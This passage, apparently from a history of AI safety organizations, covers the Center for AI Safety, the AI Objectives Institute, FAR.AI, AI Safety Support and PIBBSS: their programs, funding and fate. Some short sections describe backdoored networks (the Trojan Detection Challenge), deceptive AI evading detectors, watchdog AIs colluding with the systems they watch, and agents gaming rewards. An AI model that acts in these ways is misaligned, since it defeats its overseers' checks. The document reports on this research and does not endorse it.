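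Apart counted more than 8,700 participants in October 2026, up from about 5,000 in November 2025, and more than 1,700 projects, up from 485 reports. Two sprints in 2026 brought in 450 entries, which explains part of the increase in projects, though Apart may also have changed what it counts. The number of fellows was 105 in both spring and November 2025, and "100+" in October 2026.

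## How did the Center for AI Safety grow in its first year?

The Center for AI Safety started in San Francisco in the same year as Apart Research. It paid its first students for nine weeks, whereas Apart Research asked newcomers for a weekend. In the fullest report from that time, *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, the student program's manager, Woodside, wrote that just over 100 students began the course and 63 finished it. Less than a year later, the Center had received at least $17 million in grants, and hundreds of experts and public figures had signed its warning about human extinction.

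Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center with Oliver Zhang, was finishing a computer science doctorate at Berkeley in 2022. He had gone into AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Early on, he spent one week making AI systems more capable, to earn the freedom to choose his own research, and devised GELU that week, a component that many language models later used. Zhang, posting as Oliver Z, wrote in an early hiring notice that the Center's mission was to promote safety and concern about existential risk among machine-learning researchers in general. He hoped that most of them would learn the arguments for AI risk and that a significant proportion would work on it.

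### Safety as ordinary machine learning

Hendrycks thought that machine-learning researchers had the best record of solving technical problems in AI, and that they therefore needed to work on safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) set out four problems he considered ready for them: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering a system) and systemic safety (reducing the hazards around a system's deployment).

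The paper was cautious about extinction. Hendrycks later explained that he and his co-authors, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had written it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. In 2022 he and Woodside, an undergraduate on leave from Yale, gave their full reasoning in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*.

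The posts recommend that safety researchers adopt the habits that had worked in the rest of machine learning. Researchers should break a distant goal into small problems that exist in current systems, measure progress on each numerically, and persuade anonymous reviewers that the results matter. The posts also recommend paying attention to the institutions around a system, including regulation, competition and the safety culture of its builders.

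Hendrycks and Woodside added a rule against what they called capabilities externalities, advances in general ability that are a side effect of safety research. They thought a large safety field would be dangerous if its research also made AI more powerful. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise wanted researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities.

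The rule requires splitting up goals that sound entirely safe. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, claims to be 90% sure each time and gets 70 right. Teaching it enough to get 90 right would fix the mismatch by making it more capable. Teaching it to claim only 70% confidence would fix the mismatch without adding to its knowledge, and Hendrycks and Woodside counted only this as a safety gain.

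They criticized learning from human preferences, a method used to train OpenAI's models, for the same reason. People prefer smarter answers, so a model that learns their preferences also becomes more useful in general.

### A score for noticing the unfamiliar

A benchmark for anomaly detection, for example, was meant to improve how well systems flag inputs unlike the examples they learned from. This matters for safety because a system that recognizes an unfamiliar situation can stop or ask for help, as Aligned AI's classifier also needed to do when shown a lion in snow.

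The usual score is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Hendrycks and Woodside compared this score with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that networks learn to sort into categories. More accurate networks tended to detect anomalies better, but the trend line reached only about 88% at perfect ImageNet accuracy, so better classifiers alone would not produce a perfect detector.

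Suppose each extra point of accuracy goes with one extra point of detection, and a network with 75% accuracy scores 63% on detection. One team builds a network with 80% accuracy that scores 68%. Another team keeps the original network and also reaches 68% by finding a better way to read its outputs. Both teams gain five points, but researchers pursuing accuracy would have made the first team's gain anyway. Hendrycks wanted results like the second team's, which improve detection without relying on higher accuracy.

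The second team can also publish an ordinary paper, with a score that other researchers can try to beat. Researchers could take part without believing that AI could cause human extinction, so benchmarks were a good way to reach people who would have ignored an argument about superintelligence. However, some of them might work on the problems without ever becoming interested in the larger risk.

### Was it too far from the hard problem?

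Many alignment researchers thought the difficult case was a system much more intelligent than its makers. Such a system would search for any flaw in its safeguards, so a detector that catches 99.99% of bad behavior might be no better than one that catches 99.9%. On this view, scores on image classifiers measure something that will not matter once such a system exists, and humanity may have only one chance to get the first one right.

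Hendrycks and Woodside replied that safeguards can adapt as well. Large companies pursue profit, but in many societies they don't hire assassins to kill their competitors' leaders, because governments watch and can punish them. In the same way, AI watchdogs and lie detectors could restrain another AI, as long as no system was vastly stronger than all the others and the watchdogs didn't collude with the AI they were watching. They added that extinction may be all-or-nothing, but its probability can be reduced gradually.

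The reply answers the claim that imperfect defenses are worthless, but it does less to show that success on current benchmarks will carry over to the dangerous case. Unlike an unusual photograph, a deceptive AI might hide exactly what the detector looks for. Hendrycks and Woodside also had to assume that defenses would roughly keep pace with the systems they restrain, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's research on collusion gives some reason to doubt this. One reader asked how gradual improvement could make an unaligned system safe to deploy.

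Their strongest argument for starting with current systems was that researchers learn quickly when they can test an idea, while flaws can stay hidden for years even in rigorous work. In the nineteenth century, a peer-reviewed proof of the four color theorem stood for years before anyone found the mistake. A proof about a future superintelligence would be hard to check except by reading it.

Another reader worried that AI safety would inherit academia's faults. If success requires a long research record, established professors can keep out new ideas for decades, and the field might not have that long.

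*What just happened?*, a later essay about "pragmatic alignment", an approach that the three leading AI companies adopted, argues that alignment researchers helped those companies advance so much that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. The Center's rule about capabilities was an attempt to prevent that result, but it covers only what a method does to a system's abilities. Hendrycks and Woodside conceded that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, so research that passes their test could still speed up AI, though they considered this effect very small.

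### The first summer

The Center's first large program, ML Safety Scholars, taught machine learning to mostly undergraduates and then introduced them to safety research. More than 450 people applied. Students received $500 a week for nine weeks, though the program ended up lasting ten weeks with an optional final project. They studied public online courses on machine learning, then the Center's own free course, *Introduction to ML Safety*. Nine teaching assistants graded assignments and held 16 office hours a week across time zones.

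The program was too demanding for many students, and 41 dropped out, about 40% of those admitted. Every applicant had ticked a box confirming that they could spend 30 to 40 hours a week on it, but many told Woodside they had assumed this was an exaggeration. The deep learning material was so difficult that students spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three.

Women's odds of leaving were 5.5 times men's, so if 30% of the men had dropped out, about 70% of the women would have. The estimate is rough, with an 80% confidence interval from 2.6 to 12. Women more often cited other commitments or personal, family and health reasons for leaving. Woodside thought he should have offered extensions sooner and followed up with students who were falling behind.

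He also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which surprised him because he had assumed that people in effective altruism would not cheat. At least two seemed to have enrolled only for the stipend. He still considered the stipend worthwhile, since most graduates said they could not have taken part without it.

Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. The survey excluded students who left, and graduates had to complete it to receive their final payment, so the result is weak evidence about the average student. Woodside wrote that the real test would be what the students went on to do. He also thought the course should have included more of the arguments against AI risk. That criticism is fair, since he partly measured the course's success by how far it persuaded people.

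The program did not return. In a May 2023 comment under *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, Woodside told a prospective applicant that there was now only a smaller program on the safety material, for people who already knew machine learning. That fits the Center for AI Safety's stated method of trying projects, expanding the successful ones and stopping the others.

### Prizes at a conference

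The Center's other early programs were for people already doing research. In late 2022 it held a workshop at the NeurIPS conference. According to the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organizers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk. Hendrycks, one of the organizers, had mostly avoided that subject in a paper he wrote a year earlier. The organizers believed theirs was the first workshop at a leading conference to discuss existential risk openly.

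The Center also ran the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest with about $50,000 in awards. A trojan is a hidden behavior that someone has planted in a network, which behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Finding trojans is closer to detecting deception than spotting odd photographs is, because someone hid the behavior on purpose. It is still easier than finding deception that a system developed by itself, since the organizers knew what they had hidden.

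The Center later commissioned estimates of how much research its programs would cause, measured in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is roughly a year of work by an average research scientist on making systems robust to attacks. The measure gives more weight to work on more relevant topics and discounts work done in later years.

| Program | Cost | Estimated research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
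|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

By these estimates, the party was about 1,500 times as cost-effective as the summer student program. The program was also less cost-effective than paying a PhD student to study trojans for five years, which was estimated to produce 35 research years per $1 million.

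The gap comes mostly from the assumptions. The model counts a professor as ten research scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of a research scientist. It assumes that attending a workshop or social event shifts professors' research very slightly toward safety, and it multiplies that effect over many years and hundreds of people. It also values research 20% less for each year of delay, so one research year now is worth about six that take place eight years later, around when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, a research year now would be worth less than a quarter of one eight years later, and student programs would look much better.

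Nobody had measured whether professors changed their research after the social. If they didn't, the social's benefit was close to zero. The analysts warned against taking the numbers out of context, and the estimates are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for ranking the programs. Still, an organization with these beliefs would have a clear reason to turn from undergraduates to working researchers.

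### Philosophers and computers

In the philosophy fellowship, about a dozen philosophers spent seven months of 2023 studying the societal implications and risks of advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety (2023) counted 21 papers from them in its review of that year, fewer than two each but still quick for academic philosophy. The fellowship also brought in people from a discipline that the benchmarks were unlikely to reach.

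The Center then built a computing cluster, a large set of processors that outside researchers could use for safety projects. University laboratories often can't afford to run experiments on large models, so a cluster can make research possible that a prize cannot. The Center also gains some influence by deciding which projects qualify. By September 2025, the cluster was supporting about 20 research laboratories.

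### FTX money and its return address

The Center grew this quickly because two donors gave it a lot of money within about a year.

| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX | At least $6.5 million | Not itemized in public |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, robustness workshop, NeurIPS prizes |
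| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 | General support |

The Open Philanthropy amounts come from its grant page, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, and from two Good Ventures pages, *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*. The grants add up to $10.6 million, so FTX provided more than a third of the known total. In the launch post for the student program, the organizers thanked the FTX Future Fund's regranting program for funding it.

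FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the Center. The grant let the Center keep going, but the Center still might have to return the money it had received from FTX. A bankrupt company's estate can demand the return of money the company paid out before it failed, known as a clawback. The November grant would not have covered a claim for the full $6.5 million.

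On 25 October 2023, the FTX estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena, an order requiring the Center to hand over information. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX wanted details of the payments and any contracts for its investigation of transfers out of the company. The request was not yet a demand for repayment.

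As of October 2026, it is not publicly known how the request ended. The deadline for lawsuits against recipients of FTX money passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the EA Forum. A recipient should be safe if the estate had not sued it by then and it had not agreed to extend the deadline. It is also not known whether the Center had agreed to an extension or had settled.

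Also in October 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded the Center an exit grant of $1,866,559, a final payment a funder makes when it stops supporting a group.

### One sentence

On 30 May 2023, the Center published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence whose signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *CAIS Field Building* reports hundreds of signatories and coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*.

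The Center's one-sentence statement was easy to sign because it was short and the Center asked for nothing specific. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, a request that people who feared AI could still reject. Both people who wanted to stop building advanced AI and chief executives who planned to build it as fast as possible could sign the Center's statement. The signatories' agreement was therefore real but limited, and signing committed the companies to nothing.

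The statement still changed the Center's position. In 2021 Hendrycks had kept a full discussion of extinction out of a paper because many academics would not listen, and now some of the most respected academics had signed a statement that used the word. People who dismissed the risk could no longer say that nobody serious believed in it. The first-year programs probably deserve little credit, since they were for students and working researchers, and the signatories who made the news were already famous.

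Journalists and companies also began consulting the Center. The Center for AI Safety reported that by the end of 2023 it had given more than 50 major media interviews and briefings, not counting those about the Statement, and that its two newsletters had over 7,500 subscribers. It now described advocacy as a third part of its work, alongside research and field-building, and argued that safety needed regulation as well as research. In July, Peters and Roth (2023) reported in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI* that Hendrycks would advise Elon Musk's new AI company. The appointment gave him access to a developer but also tied the head of a safety organization to one of the companies whose products he was warning about.

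The Center for AI Safety was active as of September 2026, when it published CheatBench, a benchmark for how often AI agents game their rewards. In June it appointed Devin Kim, an early xAI employee, as president and set up a Frontier Security Institute to connect AI developers with national security agencies (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). An undated job-board entry, 80,000 Hours' *Center for AI Safety*, lists its staff size as 21 to 50.

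## What became of the AI Objectives Institute after its founder died?

The AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco, was about a year old when its founder, Peter Eckersley, died in September 2022. He left his colleagues a broad theory about what AI and capitalism have in common, and they had to decide what a small organization could do with it.

Eckersley was better known for his work on privacy than on AI. He spent many years as chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. He also co-founded Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. He later became the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, which develops good practices for AI with its member organizations. His own AI projects included SafeLife, a test environment for agents that learn by trial and error, and research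 on why powerful optimizing systems need some uncertainty about their ethical objectives.

Peter Eckersley founded the institute in 2021 with Brittney Gallagher and others. In *About Peter Eckersley*, he called it a new nonprofit for work on "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism". It had a grant from Jaan Tallinn by late 2021. The donation site Every.org, in its listing *Ai Objectives Institute*, gives the founding date as 2024, but that is the year the institute got its own charity status. Until then it depended on fiscal sponsors.

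### A bus route and a missing number

AI systems often pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and Eckersley thought that markets, companies and bureaucracies share this fault. He wrote that some bad market outcomes can be thought of as missing components of the objective function that markets optimize, the formula that scores each outcome. If so, aligning AI and reforming the economy are versions of one problem, and progress on either might help with the other.

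Suppose a private company runs a late-night bus past a hospital. Each night the route costs $300 and brings in $200 in fares. It is worth another $250 in total to the nurses, who would otherwise pay for taxis, and the hospital, which would otherwise struggle to fill its night shifts. The route is therefore worth $450 a night, more than it costs. But the company receives only the fares, so it loses $100 a night and cancels the route, even though nobody there wants to strand nurses.

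The city can add the missing number by paying the company $150 for every night the bus runs on time. The route now makes $50 a night, so the company restores it. Then a manager notices that the bus is usually late because of the detour to the hospital. Without the detour, the route costs $180 and brings in $110 in fares, so with the city's payment the company makes $80. The company drops the detour, and the bus is always on time but no longer stops at the hospital.

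This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI system that planned the routes and was rewarded for punctual buses could find the same shortcut. Eckersley thought the institute had at first said too little about this second kind of failure. Taxes, subsidies, regulation and product labels can all fail in this way, and he considered such failures deeply analogous to AI safety failures.

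The comparison works better for a single company with a clear target than for a whole market. A reader objected to Eckersley's argument that a market has no source code in which anyone could change an objective. It is a group of people making voluntary trades, and bad results come when people pursuing their own interests can't reach an outcome they would all prefer. The nurses and the hospital would gain $250 a night from a bus that needs only $100 more to break even. They could pay for it between them, but each would rather leave that to the others, so the bus disappears even though their objectives are reasonable.

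The analogy also breaks down because the two faults can't be corrected in the same ways. Developers can run an AI system through thousands of tests and retrain it, while a city can't rerun last year with a different subsidy. But a company's employees can object or resign, and the city can end its contract. The manager in the example also knows what the city wanted, whereas an AI system may have learned the wrong goal without anyone noticing, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Even a well-chosen reward therefore doesn't guarantee the intended behavior.

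The same reader pointed out that economists have written extensively about the failures of both markets and regulators, and asked how the institute's approach compared with that work. The question was fair, because charging companies for the harm they do to others is an old idea in economics. Eckersley wanted an "algorithmic approach" to deciding whether and how to add missing incentives, which would be new if it worked. But the phrase only described a goal, as "concept extrapolation" did for Aligned AI before the company had an algorithm.

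### Whose objectives?

One of the recommenders who advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2021 considered the institute strongly harmful. As he understood it, the institute wanted to bring AI under democratic control and then use it to enforce a political agenda. He opposed that agenda, and he also thought nobody should try this with any agenda, because it encourages a fight over who controls AI. The fund's process allowed the institute to receive its grant despite his objection.

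Eckersley replied that the group was trying hard not to have an agenda of that kind and was looking for advisers with different political views. He blamed the misunderstanding on the group's early publicity and said his argument did not imply dismantling markets or capitalism. The critic was willing to talk but said the publicity was highly misleading if the group had no political agenda. Another commenter thought that any group that calls capitalism suboptimal will make some people suspect it has a more radical plan.

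Eckersley thought people on the left and right disagree partly because they have different beliefs about how often markets and interventions fail. In the bus example, the subsidy creates $150 of value a night if the company keeps the hospital stop. If the company drops the stop, the subsidy supports a route that costs $180 and is worth only $110, a loss of $70. The subsidy is therefore worth trying if the chance of the company dropping the stop is below about 68%. A voter who puts that chance at 20% will support the subsidy and one who puts it at 80% will oppose it, although both want nurses to get home.

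A research institute can provide better evidence about how often such schemes fail, which could bring those two voters closer together. But that evidence can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about whether the city should spend money on nurses at all. Eckersley accepted this, and said the institute would avoid taking strong positions on which goals society should pursue, although it might take positions on how society should choose them. How society should choose its goals is also a political question, so the critic's worry didn't depend entirely on bad publicity.

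### Turan and the turn to tools

About a week before he died, Eckersley approached Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, about the institute's future. Turan took over as its leader. IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, summarized a *Wired* report on the succession that March. According to the summary, the institute wanted to steer AI's objectives away from destructive forces such as income inequality, the climate crisis and "rampant nationalism", and did not want to restrain AI's progress.

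Under Turan, the AI Objectives Institute chose its projects by the principle of differential technological development, which means trying to get protective technologies built before dangerous ones. The institute gave three reasons for this choice: the approach doesn't require an accurate forecast of what AI will do, it can help at any stage of a technology's development, and it allows progress without directly opposing the incentives that companies already face.

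The third reason marks a change of emphasis, since Eckersley had started from the claim that those incentives were the problem. The institute presented the new strategy as a complement to changing incentives. It was also much easier for a group with a few staff to carry out, because a team can build software in months but needs a government's cooperation to redesign a market.

The institute planned to apply existing models and do no research on making them more powerful. It would leave technical alignment and interpretability to others except where they affected how institutions use AI. Its projects still covered a wide range. One was a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, a design by the researcher known as Davidad in which people and AI systems each handle a bounded part of a problem, with human oversight where the parts connect. Like Conjecture with cognitive emulation, the institute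 had to show that its modular design could match a single large model, and it planned to start with limited learning tasks.

Other projects were closer to consumer products. Moral Mirror was a prototype for keeping a journal with an AI's help, and Lucid Lens was meant to help people see who made a piece of online content and why. The institute also planned a theoretical paper that would treat the arrival of new technology as a repeated game. In each round, a civilization uses some of its new abilities, which leaves it more or less able to make good decisions in the next. For example, a society that lets AI fill its news with falsehoods will be worse at deciding what to do about the next AI.

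### How Talk to the City works

Talk to the City, the institute's best-known tool, is meant to help with those decisions. It uses a language model to analyze what many people have written in their own words. A survey with fixed answers is easy to count but can only reveal opinions its designers thought of. Open questions let people raise other opinions, but they produce more text than most organizations have time to read.

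Suppose a union asks 600 members how software has changed their jobs. One writes, "The new system keeps giving me split shifts and my manager can't tell me why. I'd be fine with it if we could swap." The model first breaks this into three claims: the system assigns split shifts, managers can't explain its decisions, and workers should be able to swap shifts. A tool that put the whole comment into one category would lose two of these points.

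The tool then groups claims that mean roughly the same thing. One group might contain complaints from 90 members that nobody can explain the software. The model writes a heading and a short summary for each group, and the union gets a report of a few pages organized by topic. Each summary links to the claims it covers, and each claim links to the original comment, so a union official who doubts that 90 people said this can read what they wrote.

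For the last stage of the early design, the AI Objectives Institute planned to give each cluster of opinion its own chatbot, so that a reader could question one representing, say, the members who dislike the software. The institute described the result as a simulation of what a citizens' assembly for that group might look like. It also wanted to learn whether models could find the main disagreements within a group and the options that every side would accept.

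Unions are also the best documented example of the use of Talk to the City. The institute's early plans mentioned union decision-making as one application, along with finding out what people in refugee camps need. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute supported work with labor unions through the tool under its grant program *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, which had decisions due in June 2025 and likely grants of $100,000 to $500,000. The funder's one-line summary does not name the unions or describe any results, so it is evidence that the tool found a serious user, but not that it improved the users' decisions.

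### What the summaries can miss

The links let a reader check what is in a report, but not what the model left out. If the 600 members made 1,200 claims and the model missed 5% of them, the report would lack 60. That would hardly matter if the omissions were random, but if most came from members writing in a second language, the report could omit a complaint shared by that whole group. The union would have to read a random sample of the original comments to find such omissions.

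Grouping also requires judgment. Some members may want to get rid of the scheduling software and others only to fix it. If a model groups both under "dissatisfaction with scheduling", it hides the choice the union needs to make. The number of claims in a group also isn't a reliable measure of support, because people who answer open questions tend to have strong feelings, and one person can submit many comments.

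The chatbots were the riskiest part of the design. If an official asked the chatbot representing the 90 members whether they would strike over the software, it would produce a fluent answer even though nobody had asked the members about a strike. The official might then act on an opinion that none of them held. The institute acknowledged that language models were not yet reliable or intelligible enough for some uses, and it planned to begin with small experiments to find where people relied on them too much.

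Even a perfect report from Talk to the City would achieve only part of what Eckersley wanted. In the bus example, it could reveal to the city that nurses were complaining about the missing stop, which the punctuality figures would never show. The city would then have a better idea of what its subsidy should reward, but the company's incentives would stay the same until somebody rewrote the contract.

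### Money, new leaders and the institute in 2026

The institute found funders under Turan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* listed $492,000 for its general support, payable through another charity, the Goodly Institute, but warned that some of the listed grants might not go ahead. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute recommended a $500,000 grant for Talk to the City and Moral Mirror (*AI Objectives Institute*, 2023). With Tallinn's $485,000 from 2021, the total is nearly $1.5 million in about two years.

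At $200,000 a year per employee, this would pay for about seven years of one person's work, and the institute had at least seven projects. Volunteers from leading AI laboratories helped, which is partly why it could attempt so many. Still, a year of work is enough to build a prototype but seldom enough to find out whether people benefit from it. Talk to the City seems to have lasted best, perhaps because it was clear who would use it.

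By March 2024, the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI • Objectives • Institute* (2023), a directory entry that the institute had claimed, listed three projects and did not include Moral Mirror. The three were Talk to the City, a Lucid Lens product called StraightLines, and the AI Supply Chain Observatory, which aimed to give early warning of supply chain disruptions.

In 2024 Turan became chief executive of Metaculus, a forecasting site that had worked with the institute on Talk to the City, and Colleen McKenzie became the institute's executive director. Turan later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with the Prague group. McKenzie was the institute's third leader in about three years, and each time the leadership changed, the institute was still deciding which of its projects mattered most.

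The AI Objectives Institute's latest description of itself is closer to Eckersley's original idea than its 2023 plans were. A copy of its home page held by a search index in March 2026 calls it a lab for "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures" and lists markets and bureaucracies alongside AI as systems to improve. The institute was advertising for economists, engineers and writers. Its 2024 directory entry gave broad public input and scalable cooperation as the means to its goals. The home page adds free markets, which some people had suspected Eckersley of wanting to abolish.

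The institute counts as active as of March 2026, although a home page is thin evidence, and its state in October 2026 is unclear.

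## What happened to the other small groups of those years?

The AI Objectives Institute's history is fairly easy to follow because it had a well-known founder and its main grants are public. Most small alignment groups of 2021 and 2022 left a thinner record. Some closed, and readers who look only at names that are still familiar will miss them.

### Which groups to count

In August 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland posted an overview on LessWrong of who was doing what in technical alignment. Its entries, about two dozen, range from teams at OpenAI and DeepMind to university laboratories and people working alone. Larsen and Lifland wrote it before anyone knew which groups would last, so it is a better starting point than a present-day directory.

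Only some of the entries are organizations that started in 2021 or 2022. Of these, Anthropic, ARC and Redwood Research were already larger than the rest, and the sections above cover Aligned AI, Encultured, Conjecture and the Center for AI Safety. The remaining groups are the Fund for Alignment Research, Team Shard and Refine, an incubator Conjecture ran once.

The overview covers technical research, so it mostly omits training programs and policy work. This section adds the PIBBSS fellowship, ALTER in Israel, AI Safety Support, and Cavendish Labs in Vermont. The last two may fall outside 2021 and 2022. AI Safety Support was running by May 2021 and may have started before that year, and Cavendish Labs seems to have announced itself around the start of 2023.

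### FAR.AI, which grew

Ethan Perez, Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi led the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) when it launched in mid-2022. Perez had just finished his doctorate and the other three were still working on theirs. In its launch post, FAR explained that many academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution or hiring process to find them, while many talented people wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to enter the field.

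FAR offered "a technical team as a service". Researchers who needed a programmer could already go to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an older charity, which mostly hired people its partners had asked for and handled the administration. FAR recruited, trained and managed its own engineers, then lent them to researchers, who no longer had to find their own. When it was short of engineers, FAR chose whom to help, and it said it would favor the agendas it thought most promising. At first its engineers worked mainly for FAR's own four leaders, and also on trial collaborations with two professors' laboratories.

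The help was free at first because FAR had grants. Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for salaries and equipment, and Perez planned to hire four engineers with it. Open Philanthropy later granted $463,693 for 18 months. The first support came in October 2021, about nine months before the launch. FAR offered engineers $50 to $100 an hour, or $100,000 to $200,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. The $425,800 would have paid four engineers for about a year at the lowest rate and little more than six months at the highest.

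According to the job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022), FAR was a project of a charity called Players Philanthropy Fund and could not hire anyone directly, so the people who worked for it had to be contractors. This fiscal sponsorship had let FAR start quickly, but it was awkward for a group whose purpose was to build a team.

One of FAR's early projects was a method for training language models on written feedback. Rankings show a model only which answers people prefer. A written comment on a summary, such as "this leaves out the date of the trial", also shows it what to fix, so the model may need fewer judgments. FAR also launched a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and planned to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than people do.

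The organization is now called FAR.AI and is much larger. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main donors that made commitments to it in 2025. The total is more than 30 times its first two grants combined. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers within a year, start a team on technical questions in AI policy, and train at least 20 fellows a year.

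Much of FAR.AI's money is for other people's work. FAR.AI still helps outside researchers, but mainly with money and events. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) records $6.65 million over two years for events and field-building. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a further $12 million from Open Philanthropy, which FAR.AI gives to academics and independent researchers. The organization considered only people nominated by trusted experts, because it lacked the staff to assess open applications. One grant supports Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who is trying to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than people.

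FAR.AI said that more money from more donors would let it offer researchers competitive long-term jobs, run programs that outlast a single grant, survive changes in funding, and stay independent of the companies and governments it works with. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it asked for up to $4 million more a year for work its existing donors didn't cover, including red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

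A likely reason donors supported FAR.AI's growth is that it had research to show them. It says its work on adversarial robustness, or how well a system withstands deliberate attacks, revealed critical vulnerabilities even in superhuman systems, a claim outsiders can test. Its goal of three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028 will be harder to check because FAR.AI has not defined a breakthrough.

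Gleave is now FAR.AI's chief executive. The team list on its home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, does not include Perez, Emmons or Shi. FAR.AI counts as active as of January 2026 because its purpose is still to speed up safety research, though no longer mainly by lending engineers.

### AI Safety Support, which closed

AI Safety Support had raised $425,000 by July 2022, about the size of FAR's first grant, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund each gave $200,000, and EA Funds gave $25,000. The references in EA Forum's *AI Safety Support* date the first of these grants to a 2021 round.

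The group helped people who wanted to work on AI safety. Newcomers could talk to someone about how the field worked and where they might fit in. It also published a newsletter, ran an online chat group for alignment researchers, offered free health coaching, acted as fiscal sponsor for other people's projects, and kept a long list of resources called Lots of Links. In January 2023 it announced a website for training programs.

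JJ Hepburn announced the closure on 30 July 2023 in a post titled *Shutting down AI Safety Support*. When a reader asked which factors other than funding had contributed, another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, lack of money was the entire reason. This explanation is plausible but not certain. The known grants support it, because the FTX Future Fund had provided nearly half of the total and had shut down eight months earlier.

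The commenter also thought that the group could not easily start again, because "People who don't get paid tend to quit and move on". A research group that closes leaves papers that others can use, but much of what AI Safety Support offered was time to talk with people who knew the field, and a late grant can't bring that back once those people have taken other jobs.

Its results were also hard to see. One reader thanked Hepburn for four of the services and added that they had probably used others without realizing who ran them. If a newcomer gets advice from AI Safety Support, joins a fellowship and then finds a research job, the fellowship can report the placement. Apart Research had trouble proving its effect on careers even though it had a record of everyone who submitted a report, and this would have been harder for a group that mostly answered questions.

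AI Safety Support is considered dissolved as of July 2023. Its website was still online in March 2026, mainly to host Lots of Links.

### Philosophers, biologists and physicists

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Its organizers thought that researchers who study brains, ecosystems, markets or legal systems already understood a lot about intelligent behavior that could be useful for alignment. Evolutionary biologists, for example, know of many cases in which selection for one trait also produced another. Similarly, a training process that rewards one behavior can yield an unexpected goal, although evolution has no engineer who can stop it and start again. The organizers wanted fellows to look for such differences as well as the similarities.

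The first fellowship ran for 12 weeks in the summer of 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows were philosophers, four came from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, and three from biology. They first spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. Each fellow received $3,000 a month, or about $180,000 for all 20. The source of the money is not known.

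In a review of its program, PIBBSS judged that at least six to ten fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, including a study of how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. It thought the program had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment before. If that is right, the stipends cost $15,000 for each of those 12, not counting staff, travel and two retreats. The claim is more plausible than a similar one about hackathon participants, because a chemist who has never read about alignment is less likely to have entered the field anyway. But the organizers were judging their own program, and they acknowledged that it was too early to know who would stay in the field.

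Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, six said mentoring had been a better use of their time than the alternative and two said it was equally good. The other two presumably thought it was worse.

The main weakness of PIBBSS was that its fellows wrote up too little. Many aimed for papers to help their academic careers, and papers take much longer than forum posts, so other alignment researchers did not see their ideas for some time. Apart Research's participants, by contrast, had to finish a report in 48 hours, and many had no time to develop it. PIBBSS also taught too little machine learning for some projects and attracted few legal or political theorists.

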